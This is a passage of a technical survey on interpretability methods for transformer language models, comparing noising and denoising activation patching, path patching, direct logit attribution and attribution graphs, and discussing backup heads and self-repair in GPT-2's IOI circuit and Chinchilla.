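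Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the role of distance more directly on six IOI heads with different functions. They moved each head's patched output gradually from its clean value to its counterfactual value, and the size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance. INT became increasingly negative for name mover 9.9 and increasingly positive for S-inhibition head 8.6. Because the experiment varied only the component's output, it supports the distance factor in the bound but doesn't test the bypass's contribution.

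### Compiled models as benchmarks

Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 Tracr programs used to test circuit-finding methods. In 99 of them, INT was below 0.00001 in absolute value for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output.

Noising and denoising give every component the same score on the 99 programs, so a method based on either one can recover the right circuit in those programs and still miss backup heads in GPT-2. The 30 remaining programs would be a harder test.

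The programs come from the repository of *InterpBench* (2024), a benchmark that also includes 85 transformers trained to implement the circuits of Tracr models. The trained transformers have up to four attention heads per layer, some outside the circuit, which makes them more realistic than the compiled versions. Another model in the benchmark follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit. The count of 99 applies only to the compiled programs, and components in the trained models could interact more.

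### Head 9.9

For their case study, Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired 1,000 IOI sentences with sentences that used the same templates but were about three unrelated people. They then noised and denoised each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small.

Denoising name mover 9.9 raises the logit difference by 2.575, the largest effect of any head. Noising it lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest effect. INT is therefore 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281. Inserting the head's clean output multiplies the odds of "Mary" over "John" by about 13, while removing that output from the clean run divides them by only about 1.3.

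If the counterfactual sentence is about Alice, Bob and Charlie, nothing else in the model favors Mary over John, so the patched output supplies the whole preference. In the clean sentence, other heads also promote "Mary", and the negative name movers suppress it. Nanda reports that zero-ablating head 9.9 shifts the direct contributions of a later backup name mover and a later negative name mover toward the right answer, which offsets some of the loss. The negative name movers can't attend to Mary in a sentence that doesn't mention her, which probably explains some of the difference between the two scores.

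The result for name mover 9.6 is even more misleading. It ranks second under denoising, with a PIE of 1.085, but noising it raises the logit difference by 0.473. Ranked by noising alone, it would be 142nd of 144 heads, next to the negative name movers, even though it copies the right name to the output.

### Which groups of heads each method misses

The same disagreement follows the functional groups that Wang and colleagues identified. The table gives each group's range of scores, with heads ranked from most helpful to most harmful. Its second row covers the four backup heads (10.10, 10.6, 10.1 and 9.0) that Wang and colleagues described as behaving like name movers.

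| Group | PIE (denoising) | TIE (noising) | Denoising ranks | Noising ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.82 to 2.58 | −0.47 to 0.38 | 1–3 | 10–142 |
| Four backup name movers | 0.08 to 0.48 | −0.02 to 0.18 | 4–12 | 15–128 |
| S-inhibition heads | −0.02 to 0.25 | 0.51 to 1.21 | 7–133 | 1–6 |
| Duplicate-token heads | −0.14 to 0.00 | 0.17 to 0.54 | 63–139 | 5–16 |
| Induction heads | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.11 to 1.08 | 19–59 | 2–22 |
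| Previous-token heads | −0.01 to 0.00 | 0.06 to 0.45 | 62–123 | 7–26 |
| Negative name movers | −1.61 to −0.85 | −1.25 to −0.83 | 143–144 | 143–144 |

Noising ranks the four backup heads low because the rest of the model is running on the clean prompt, where the correct name, Mary, already has plenty of support. Each head's output therefore adds less than it does in a sentence that gives no reason to prefer Mary. Head 9.0, for example, falls from rank 12 to rank 128.

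Denoising does not reveal the contribution of the heads that detect the repeated name. In the clean run, a duplicate-token head's output at the second "John" signals that the name has occurred before. When this output is inserted into the run on the sentence about Alice, Bob and Charlie, the signal may still reach the S-inhibition heads and redirect the name movers. But the name movers can then copy only Alice, Bob or Charlie, while the score compares Mary with John, so the signal cannot affect the score unless the original names are present elsewhere in the model.

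S-inhibition head 8.6 depends on those names in the same way. It ranks first among all heads by noising, with a TIE of 1.214, but 133rd by denoising, with a PIE of −0.021. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads rank in the top 26 by noising, but only induction head 5.5 does by denoising.

These scores are averages over 1,000 prompt pairs, which is enough to estimate them precisely. But for 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the PIE's standard deviation across pairs exceeds the absolute value of its mean, so most of the averages poorly predict a head's effect on a single sentence.

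### From logic gates to measured interaction

The AND and OR gates explain part of this pattern. Heimersheim and Nanda also illustrated the difference between noising and denoising with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron promotes "Prize" in response to the combination. The counterfactual prompt consists of random words.

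Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, since removing any of them breaks the behavior. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because the neuron's clean output already reflects everything that came before it. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore describe a successful denoising patch as a cross-section of the circuit, because it restores the answer even though the components before it remain corrupted. Name movers come late in the IOI circuit and duplicate-token heads come early, so their denoising scores fit this description.

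Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured some effects that AND and OR gates can't represent. Restoring an input to either gate never lowers its output, so neither gate can produce head 9.6's positive PIE and negative TIE. Negative name mover 10.7 has a PIE of −1.614 and a TIE of −1.249. Its INT is positive, like that of an input to an AND gate, but only because the head's negative effect is smaller in the clean run. Many heads also fall between the two gates. S-inhibition head 8.10 has a PIE of 0.254 and a TIE of 0.960, so it has some effect on its own and almost four times as much when the rest of the model sees the clean prompt.

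Heimersheim and Nanda expected compensation to lower a component's noising score, but usually not enough to hide the component. They cited an estimate that backup replaces about 70% of what is lost, which would leave 30% visible. Head 9.9's TIE is only 11% of its PIE, and head 9.6's TIE has the opposite sign from its PIE. These figures don't refute the 70% estimate, because a PIE isn't the same as a head's direct contribution in the clean run. But they make it unsafe to assume that noising will reveal an important head.

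One response is to run both experiments. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) finds one circuit by noising and another by denoising, then compares the connections in each. It assigns a connection to an AND gate if only noising finds it, to an OR gate if only denoising does, and to an ADDER gate, whose inputs add, if both do. In the paper's experiments, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, and AND gates linked paths for different functions that the task required. These assignments depend on the cutoff the researcher sets for each method. A head like 8.10 could count as part of an AND gate under a strict denoising cutoff and as part of an ADDER gate under a looser one. Chen and colleagues propose a score for detecting mismatched cutoffs.

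*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports both results for each head, calling the denoising result "sufficiency" and the noising result "necessity". It interprets high necessity as a sign that backup heads can't make up for the disruption. Low necessity may mean that the head is unimportant or that other heads compensate for it. High sufficiency in the same head favors compensation or redundancy. When both scores use the same scale, subtracting sufficiency from necessity gives INT without further experiments.

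### Choosing the counterfactual prompt

Heimersheim and Nanda list several counterfactual prompts for IOI that reveal different heads. Reversing the order in which the names first appear moves the correct answer to a different position without changing the answer itself. Replacing one name so that no name repeats tests for heads that respond to repetition. Replacing all the names affects every part of the circuit.

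Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small prompt changes for exploring an unfamiliar behavior, because these show what each component tracks, and varied changes for confirming a proposed circuit. Small changes also make denoising more sensitive and noising less so. But exploring with swapped names alone would miss much of the IOI circuit. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, noising with swapped names leaves all four induction heads outside the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second with unrelated names. Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to try several counterfactuals matters more here than their preference for small changes.

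In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda measured how the choice of corruption affects denoising. They corrupted 500 IOI sentences in two ways, by replacing the second "John" with "Mary" and by adding random noise to that word's embedding. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With probability as the outcome, they detected one of the three name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads when they replaced the name. When they added noise, they detected no name movers and two S-inhibition heads.

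Denoising with unrelated names, by contrast, ranks all three name movers highest. The likely reason for the difference is that the swapped sentence still contains both Mary and John. Other heads can copy John to the output, and the negative name movers can attend to Mary, so a single restored name mover is opposed much more strongly than it is with unrelated names.

Random noise also produces inputs unlike any the model normally receives. In Zhang and Nanda's experiment, head 0.10 normally helps by detecting the repeated name, but under noise it appeared to harm performance, and its attention to the first "John" largely disappeared. Outside IOI, Zhang and Nanda patched groups of MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts. Random noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak with ordinary word replacements.

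Swapped names can also make a damaging patch look helpful. If the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, it is about −4 on the swapped one. Nanda points out that a patch that only destroys the model's preference brings the difference to 0, and so appears to restore half of the behavior. With unrelated names, the difference starts near 0, so the same damage appears to restore almost nothing. Checking the logits of "Mary" and "John" separately shows whether a patch has promoted the right answer or only suppressed the wrong one.

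### What a negative interaction leaves unexplained

A negative INT shows that a head's output matters less when the bypass carries the clean prompt, but it doesn't identify which other part of the model causes this. The responsible part could be another head that promotes the same name, a head that reacts to the patch, or the final normalization.

The sign of INT can mislead, as the backup heads show. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 all have negative INT, which suggests that they duplicate the work of the name movers and should matter more without them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that these three heads had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were also ablated. Backup head 10.2, whose INT is only −0.07, became several times more important when the name movers were ablated.

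## Path patching and other ways of holding later computation fixed

Researchers can't tell from a low noising score alone whether later parts of the model compensated. To find out, they can change one component while freezing chosen later components at the values they had in the run without the change. The frozen components can't respond, so any remaining effect reached the output by other paths. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced to trace the IOI circuit, is the best-known method of this kind.

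### The path patching algorithm

Path patching measures how one component, the sender, affects the model's answer through one chosen input to a later computation, the receiver. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual stream from which the model computes the logits. For example, the sender could be S-inhibition head 8.6 and the receiver could be the query input of name mover head 9.9.

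1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the counterfactual prompt, and save all activations from both runs.
2. Start a third run on the clean prompt. Give head 8.6 its counterfactual output and hold every other attention head at its clean output. MLPs and normalization steps recompute.
3. During this run, compute the query that head 9.9 would now form, and save it. Head 9.9's own output stays frozen, so the change goes no further.
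4. Run the clean prompt once more with only the saved query inserted. Everything after the query recomputes.
5. Subtract the resulting logit difference from that of the unmodified clean run.

Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 prompt pairs and worked backward from the answer. The three name movers and the two negative name movers had the largest effects when the final residual stream was the receiver. They then found the S-inhibition heads by using the name movers' queries as receivers, and after two further rounds they found the heads that detect the repeated name.

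When the receiver is the final residual stream, the method has a compact formula. Let L(a) be the outputs of all later heads on the clean prompt. Path patching then estimates

Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'), L(a))

This is a path-specific effect, in which the change from M(a) to M(a') affects the output only through paths that avoid later heads. Subtracting the ordinary noising effect, Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')), from it leaves the part of the compensation due to the frozen heads.

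Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from the prompt to the output. Their example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path through the network. The experimenter can give each occurrence its own prompt:

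f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Setting only x₃ to the counterfactual prompt measures what f₁ does with the output of f₀. This requires f₀ to pass its counterfactual value to f₁ and its clean value directly to the output. A node that needs two values at once like this is called a recanting witness, and the experimenter handles it by computing f₀ twice, once on each prompt. Every added layer doubles the number of paths, so testing each path separately soon becomes impractical.

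### What the algorithm leaves free to respond

Path patching freezes only attention heads, so the sender's direct effect, as Wang and colleagues measure it, includes the response of any MLP between the sender and the receiver. A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a head writes 2 toward the right answer, a later MLP subtracts a quarter of whatever that head writes, and a backup head writes 1 if the first head's output is missing. The intact logit difference is 1.5. Replacing the first head's output with zero then has these effects:

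| Frozen at clean values | Logit difference after the replacement | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.5 |
| Later heads | 0 | 1.5 |
| Later heads and MLPs | −0.5 | 2 |

Compensation is therefore 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Measuring the direct effect with path patching would give a compensation of 1 instead, because the MLP's half unit of erasure would count as part of the head's direct effect.

It's hard to say how much of this happens in the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did the task well when they removed any single MLP except the first, but failed when they removed all the later ones. So the MLPs matter jointly, and the path patching scores can't separate their responses from the heads' direct contributions.

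With an intermediate receiver, the score includes more compensation. After step 4 inserts the altered query into head 9.9, all later heads recompute, including the backup and negative name movers in layers 10 and 11. The score for head 8.6 therefore excludes the responses of heads before the receiver but includes those of heads after it. With several receivers, the algorithm computes each one's new value separately and inserts them all together. The change in head 9.9 then doesn't affect the query of name mover 10.0, although it can still affect heads that aren't receivers.

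### Direct logit attribution

Freezing the MLPs and the final normalization as well makes further runs unnecessary. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give the derivation for a language model that uses RMS normalization, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Let z be the final residual stream at the last position, e the token embedding and m₁, …, mₙ the components' outputs at that position:

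z = e + m₁ + … + mₙ

Let σ(z) be the root mean square of z, and let w be the direction in the stream that raises the right answer's logit relative to the wrong one's. (The normalization also has learned weights, which w can absorb.) The logit difference is

Y = w·z / σ(z)

The only nonlinear part of this formula is σ(z). If σ stays at its value from the clean run, the logit difference splits into a sum:

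Y = w·e/σ + w·m₁/σ + … + w·mₙ/σ

The term w·mⱼ/σ is component j's direct logit attribution. Now set mⱼ to zero while freezing σ and all the other components. The logit difference becomes w·(z − mⱼ)/σ, so the drop is

w·z/σ − w·(z − mⱼ)/σ = w·mⱼ/σ

Direct logit attribution therefore equals the direct effect of a zero ablation, although the two differ in sign in McGrath and colleagues' formulas because they subtract in the opposite order. Replacing mⱼ with another value m' instead gives a direct effect of w·(mⱼ − m')/σ. McGrath and colleagues note that the extra term, −w·m'/σ, is usually negligible if m' comes from a prompt that doesn't favor the same answer.

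Later components never receive the zero here, so the usual objection to zero ablation, that they may rely on an earlier component's average output, does not apply. The choice of zero as a baseline still affects the result, because a component that writes the same vector on every prompt can get a large attribution even though it carries no information about the prompt. Using M(a') as the replacement removes this constant contribution.

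The method takes very little compute because one run of the model gives the attributions of all components. But it gives a score of zero to all computation at earlier positions, since only attention heads can carry information from there to the last position. It therefore misses the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the IOI circuit.

### Natural and controlled direct effects under freezing

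When the component is the treatment and the intact model is the reference, freezing later components at their values from the same prompt's clean run gives a natural direct effect. On a single prompt, this is also a controlled direct effect, with those values as the constants. If the experimenter instead freezes later components at a dataset average or at values from another prompt, the result is a controlled direct effect but not a natural one.

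Suppose a neuron receives the summed outputs of a sender and a later head, and outputs the amount by which that sum exceeds 2, or 0 if it doesn't. The sender writes 2 normally and 0 when ablated. On one prompt the later head writes 0, so the neuron outputs 0 either way and the natural direct effect is 0. If the experimenter freezes the later head at its dataset average of 1, ablating the sender lowers the neuron's output from 1 to 0, an effect of 1. If the frozen value comes from a prompt where the head writes 2, the effect is 2. All three are correct direct effects, but only the first describes the model on this prompt.

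In direct logit attribution, the values of the frozen outputs don't matter because they appear in both terms of the subtraction and cancel. Only the normalization scale σ matters, and taking it from another run multiplies every component's score by the same factor. In path patching, the frozen values can matter because the MLPs recompute, and their response to the sender can depend on the values of the frozen heads. Researchers who freeze heads at their averages should say so and shouldn't call the result a natural direct effect.

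### Direct and total effects in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to separate direct from total effects in a large model. They studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, picks the letter of the correct answer to multiple-choice questions. They used direct logit attribution to score all 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs without rerunning the model for each one. Each score was the component's direct effect on the correct letter's logit relative to the average over the four letters. Over 128 prompts, 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the summed positive direct effect.

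Lieberum and colleagues also measured the total effect of each of these 45 components by inserting its output into a run on a different question. Direct and total effects agreed only loosely. They could not explain why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. They suggested that later parts of the model might weaken overconfident logits, but also that mixing two prompts or fixing the normalization might have distorted the numbers.

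Another reason not to treat this gap as compensation is that the two effects rest on different comparisons. The direct effect compared a component's output with zero, while the total effect compared its outputs on two prompts, in a run where the rest of the model was processing another question. The gap therefore combines the response of later computation, the change of baseline, and the interaction that makes denoising and noising disagree.

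Head 18 of layer 24 showed the reverse pattern, with a small direct effect and a large total one, so direct logit attribution alone would have ranked it as minor. Lieberum and colleagues traced its influence by patching single connections. They subtracted the head's original output from a later head's input and added its output on the other question, so the change could not pass through even the MLPs. They found that head 18 helps form the queries of "correct letter" heads, which attend to the right option and copy its letter to the output.

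Lieberum and colleagues considered using total effects to exclude components whose direct contribution is later cancelled. They decided against this because the total effects varied too much between prompts and were almost all negative when the correct answer was B.

### Attribution graphs with frozen attention

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) applies the same arithmetic between parts inside the model. The arithmetic doesn't work through MLPs because they are nonlinear, so the researchers train a substitute called a cross-layer transcoder. It is made of features, which are mostly inactive units that often correspond to a recognizable concept. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones.

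For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the reconstruction errors back as constants. They also freeze the attention weights and the normalization denominators at the values they take on that prompt. The input to every feature is then a linear sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors. If feature s has activation aₛ and its connection to feature t has weight wₛₜ, the edge between them in the attribution graph is

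Aₛₜ = aₛ × wₛₜ

This is how much the input to t would fall if s were zero and every other feature kept its value. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already used frozen attention weights and transcoders to make such a graph exactly linear. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes these edges for other models.

"Direct" has a wider meaning here than in direct logit attribution. A head's attention weights are frozen, but the information it copies can still change, so a feature at the word "Mary" can have a direct edge to the output at the end of the sentence.

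| Method | Later attention heads | Later MLPs | Normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising or ablation | Recompute | Recompute | Recomputes |
| Path patching to the logits | Outputs frozen | Recompute | Recomputes |
| Direct logit attribution | Outputs frozen | Frozen | Frozen |
| Edge in an attribution graph | Weights frozen, copied content changes | Other features frozen | Frozen |

The main gap is that the graph cannot show why a head attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but leaves out the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt" that directed attention there. On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, it links the answer "B" to option B without showing how the model arrived at 1945. Head 18 in Chinchilla helps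 direct attention in this way, as do the S-inhibition heads, which change where the name movers attend. When attention weights are frozen, the effect through this route is zero.

Backup is also hard to see in these graphs. By default they include only features that are active on the prompt, so a feature that would switch on after an ablation has no node. Ameisen and colleagues say this kind of self-correction could make an ablation have less effect than the graph predicts, and suggest looking for features that are "one ablation away" from being active.

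One way to estimate a feature's influence over longer routes is to add up the strengths of all paths through the graph, after replacing the edge weights with their absolute values or setting negative ones to zero. Neither choice captures erasure. If one path promotes an answer and another cancels that effect, taking absolute values adds their strengths together, while zeroing negative weights leaves out the cancelling path.

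Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs by ablating features on 20 prompts. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is good evidence for the routes in the graph, but they kept attention frozen in these ablations too, so the test could not detect compensation through attention. They also compared how the linearized model and the original responded to a disturbance. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The errors grew considerably over further layers, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization made the sizes of the changes diverge so much.

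Later work has started to explain attention patterns as well. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so if both are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns through these interactions and add them to attribution graphs. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, based on work by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B with nodes for attention as well as MLPs. But Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, still write that researchers lack tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token. Explaining the attention a model used on one prompt also does not measure how that attention would change after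 an ablation, so an experimenter who wants to measure the change has to let the model recompute its attention.

### The cost of freezing

Freezing later computation removes compensation from the estimate, but it also removes the component's ordinary effects through later heads. Freezing holds fixed both a head that takes over when the component is removed and a head that always relies on the component's output. The direct effect is therefore a poor measure of a component's overall importance, except in the last steps of a circuit.

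A plausible choice of paths can leave out some that the model normally uses, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. They tested the standard account of induction heads, that they copy a token read directly from its embedding. They ran all the other paths into the heads' value input on counterfactual text and measured how much the model's loss changed on each token. On a scale where 0% is no better than corrupting the induction heads completely, the standard account scored 64.1%. Restoring the paths that carry the same token through first-layer heads raised the score to 86.2%. The induction heads were also reading the token indirectly, so holding those paths fixed would have understated what the first-layer heads do.

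A good score doesn't prove that the chosen paths are complete either. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine a model that decides its output by majority vote among identical components. Any majority of them reproduces the output perfectly, so including the rest can't improve the score.

Freezing also creates combinations of activations that no prompt produces. When path patching replaces the output of name mover 9.9 with its output on a sentence about Alice, Bob and Charlie, the backup heads keep the outputs they had when 9.9 was copying "Mary". The MLPs then process this mixture and may respond in a way they never do in normal use. Ordinary noising also creates a mismatch, but the later heads can respond to it as they normally would. Direct logit attribution is safer in this respect because nothing nonlinear processes the mixture, but it counts everything a component writes, including anything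 a later MLP routinely erases.

Each method freezes a different part of the model, so running several on the same component is more informative than running only one. In the example with the backup head and the erasing MLP, the drop rises from 0.5 to 1.5 when the later heads are frozen, and to 2 when the MLP is frozen as well. The backup head therefore offset 1 unit of the full drop and the MLP offset 0.5. In a real model, the split can depend on which parts are frozen first, because heads and MLPs respond to each other, so it's worth trying both orders.

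## Experiments that compare a component's direct effect with the damage from ablating it

Compensation is the amount by which a component's direct effect exceeds the total drop from ablating it. This gap would be zero if nothing later in the model reacted to the ablation.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, so later computation has made up the other 0.3.

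The gap is a net figure because some later components may depend on the head's output and do worse without it, which Rushing and Nanda call breakage. If ablating the same head lowered the right token's logit by 0.9, the gap would be −0.4. A gap of 0.3 could also come from some later heads restoring 0.4 while others lose 0.1, and a gap of zero doesn't prove that later components didn't react. For a head that lowers the right token's logit, the signs flip. If its direct effect is −0.5 and removing it raises the logit by only 0.2, the gap is −0.3, but later computation has still offset part of the change.

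The direct effect and the ablation damage have to be measured with the same replacement value, unlike in the comparison on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. Rushing and Nanda use resample ablation and approximate a head's direct effect with its direct logit attribution.

Computing these attributions for every component, with and without the ablation, also shows where the gap comes from:

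compensation = sum of the changes in later components' direct effects + change due to the final normalization

### Whole layers in Chinchilla

McGrath and colleagues made the first broad comparison of this kind, in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured the logit of the model's top token relative to the average logit over the vocabulary. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer at the last position with that layer's output on another prompt from the dataset. They averaged the results over 15 such replacement prompts, because individual replacements gave very different results.

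They expected the damage from ablating a layer to be at least as large as the layer's direct effect, since ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the damage was smaller. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the late layers, so ranking layers by one would give a different order from ranking them by the other.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recomputed every later layer's direct effect after each ablation. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the top token, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several MLP layers that normally suppress the top token also suppressed it less. They named the increase in another attention layer's contribution the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

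They then added up the changes in all later layers and compared the sum with the ablated layer's direct effect across the 1,209 prompts. The linear fit was best for attention layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. That figure measures how predictably later layers compensated, not how much of the loss they restored. A line would explain 100% of the variance even if later layers always restored exactly a tenth of the loss.

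The slope of the line gives the fraction of the loss that later layers restored. It was below one at every layer past layer 13, so these ablations still did some damage on average. In the middle layers, where restoration was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the loss. Ablating a middle layer with a direct effect of 2 would therefore cause a net loss of about 0.6.

The relation fails at both ends of the network. Early layers have almost no direct effect but a large total effect, because later layers depend on them. Little computation follows the last layers, so little can change in response to ablating them.

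### Backup and erasure give the same totals

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show two ways in which an ablation can have no effect. A component writes x, which normally equals the input u, and a later part of the model adds f(x, u):

y = x + f(x, u)

With a backup, f is 0 when x equals u, and f is u for any other value of x. With erasure, f is always −x. In both cases, setting x to 0 leaves y unchanged.

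The table gives the values for u = 2 and adds a partial version of each case. The partial erasure follows an example from Rushing and Nanda, in which a later component cancels 70% of what an earlier one wrote. In the partial backup case, a backup supplies 70% of what is missing. Setting x to 0 while holding f at its intact value gives the direct effect.

| Case | f, intact | y, intact | f, ablated | y, ablated | Direct effect | Total drop | Compensation |
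|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full backup | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Full erasure | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Partial backup | 0 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Partial erasure | −1.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

Full backup and full erasure have identical values in the last three columns, as do the two partial cases, but the values in each pair have opposite interpretations. With a full backup, the component supplied the intact model's entire output, even though its ablation score is zero. With full erasure, the component and the reaction to it together left the output unchanged, so the score of zero is the component's true net contribution and the direct effect of 2 overstates it.

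So a large direct effect with a small ablation effect doesn't establish that ablation has underestimated the component. In the toy model, the intact output distinguishes the two cases, since it is 2 with the backup and 0 with erasure. In a real model, dozens of other components add to the same logit, so its level can't distinguish them. The researcher has to compare what the later components write in the intact and ablated runs. When the component is ablated, a backup's contribution goes from near zero to positive, while an erasing component's contribution goes from negative toward zero.

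When McGrath and colleagues ablated earlier layers of Chinchilla, most of the response came from attention layers. As they ablated deeper layers, more of it came from MLPs, and at layer 23 almost all of it came from MLPs that subtracted less. Layer 23, where compensation was most predictable, is therefore mainly a case of erasure, and its modest ablation scores probably measure its net contribution better than its direct effects do.

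Real components don't always fit one case. A component whose contribution goes from −0.5 to 0.5 after an ablation has stopped erasing and started to act as a backup. Rushing and Nanda also point out that a negative contribution counts as erasure only if the earlier component causes it. If a third component upstream drives both, ablating the positive one leaves the negative contribution unchanged, and the model loses the positive one's full direct effect. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a single ablation also can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that always responds in proportion.

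### Single heads on ordinary text

Because removing a whole layer is drastic and prompts about facts are a narrow sample, Rushing and Nanda ablated one attention head at a time on The Pile, a large collection of varied text. They studied Pythia and GPT-2 models and Llama-7B, using a million tokens for the Pythia models and the two smaller GPT-2 models and fewer for the others. They measured the logit of the token that actually came next.

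Because a head usually has a sizable direct effect on only a few tokens, Rushing and Nanda averaged each head's compensation over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. Many heads in the later layers of every model had positive compensation, including heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. No attention or MLP layer follows those heads, so only the final normalization can have produced their compensation.

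Compensation was partial on average, so ablating these heads still lowered the logit a little, but it varied widely between tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of several heads in Pythia-410M, and even heads that looked well compensated on average had tokens with almost no compensation. On other tokens the compensation exceeded the direct effect, so the model predicted the next token better without the head. For head 20.14, which had substantial direct effects, they found no clear relation between the direct effect and the ablation result. They conclude that a rule such as "late heads are 70% repaired" does not hold.

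Rushing and Nanda's averages depend on their choice of tokens with a high direct effect, where the gap between direct effect and ablation damage can be largest. They would probably have found less compensation if they had picked the tokens where ablation did the most damage, because compensation reduces damage. Their averages describe what happens when a head writes strongly toward the right token, which is the relevant case for most circuit studies but isn't what happens on a typical token.

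Percentages are even harder to average. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 2 and compensation of 1 on one token, and a direct effect of 0.01 and compensation of 0.2 on another. The percentages are 50% and 2,000%, and their average is 1,025%. Dividing the summed compensation by the summed direct effect gives about 60%. Rushing and Nanda handled such extreme values by keeping only the top tokens and limiting each percentage to between 0 and 100. Limiting the values hides overcompensation and breakage, so readers should check how each paper computed its percentages before comparing them.

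The measure also misses compensation for anything except direct effects. A duplicate-token head in the IOI circuit has almost no direct effect on the answer and works by passing information to later heads. Suppose removing it would cause a drop of 1 if nothing compensated, and other heads restore half of that. The direct effect is 0 and the total drop is 0.5, so the formula gives compensation of −0.5, which looks like breakage with no compensation. Rushing and Nanda say they studied only the repair of direct effects. They mention that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have backups, but describe this evidence as anecdotal.

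### How much this matters for finding circuits

Rushing and Nanda argue that these results mostly don't undermine the search for circuits. A researcher looking for a circuit only has to decide which components belong in it, which doesn't require knowing the exact size of each effect. A few components usually matter far more than the rest. If one head has a direct effect of 3 and another has 0.1, compensation that cuts the first head's score by 70% still leaves it at 0.9, so it still ranks above the second.

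The argument holds only if compensation is incomplete and roughly even across components. Suppose two heads have direct effects of 0.5 and 0.3. If later components restore 80% of the first and none of the second, the ablation scores are 0.1 and 0.3, and a cutoff of 0.2 keeps the second head and drops the first, even though the first has the larger direct effect. Rushing and Nanda concede that uneven compensation can put borderline components on the wrong side of a cutoff, and that compensation may be complete or more than complete on some narrow sets of prompts or with some tools.

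Those exceptions are serious because circuit studies nearly always use narrow sets of prompts. The average over The Pile is a poor guide to the IOI task, where ablating all three name movers does so little damage. As a rough rule, a high ablation score is decent evidence that a component matters. When a head has a large direct effect but a low ablation score, it is worth checking what the later components did.

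### Neighboring layers that oppose each other

Erasure should also be visible without ablation, because the later component subtracts from the earlier one's output in the intact model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for such opposition between neighboring layers during ordinary runs. They summed each layer's attention and MLP outputs and measured the cosine similarity between neighboring layers' totals over about 100,000 tokens.

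In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the vectors written by neighboring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. If two neighboring layers write vectors of equal length, a similarity of −0.2 means that the second removes a fifth of what the first wrote. Layers further apart mostly wrote in unrelated or similar directions. This negative similarity between neighbors was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers and absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

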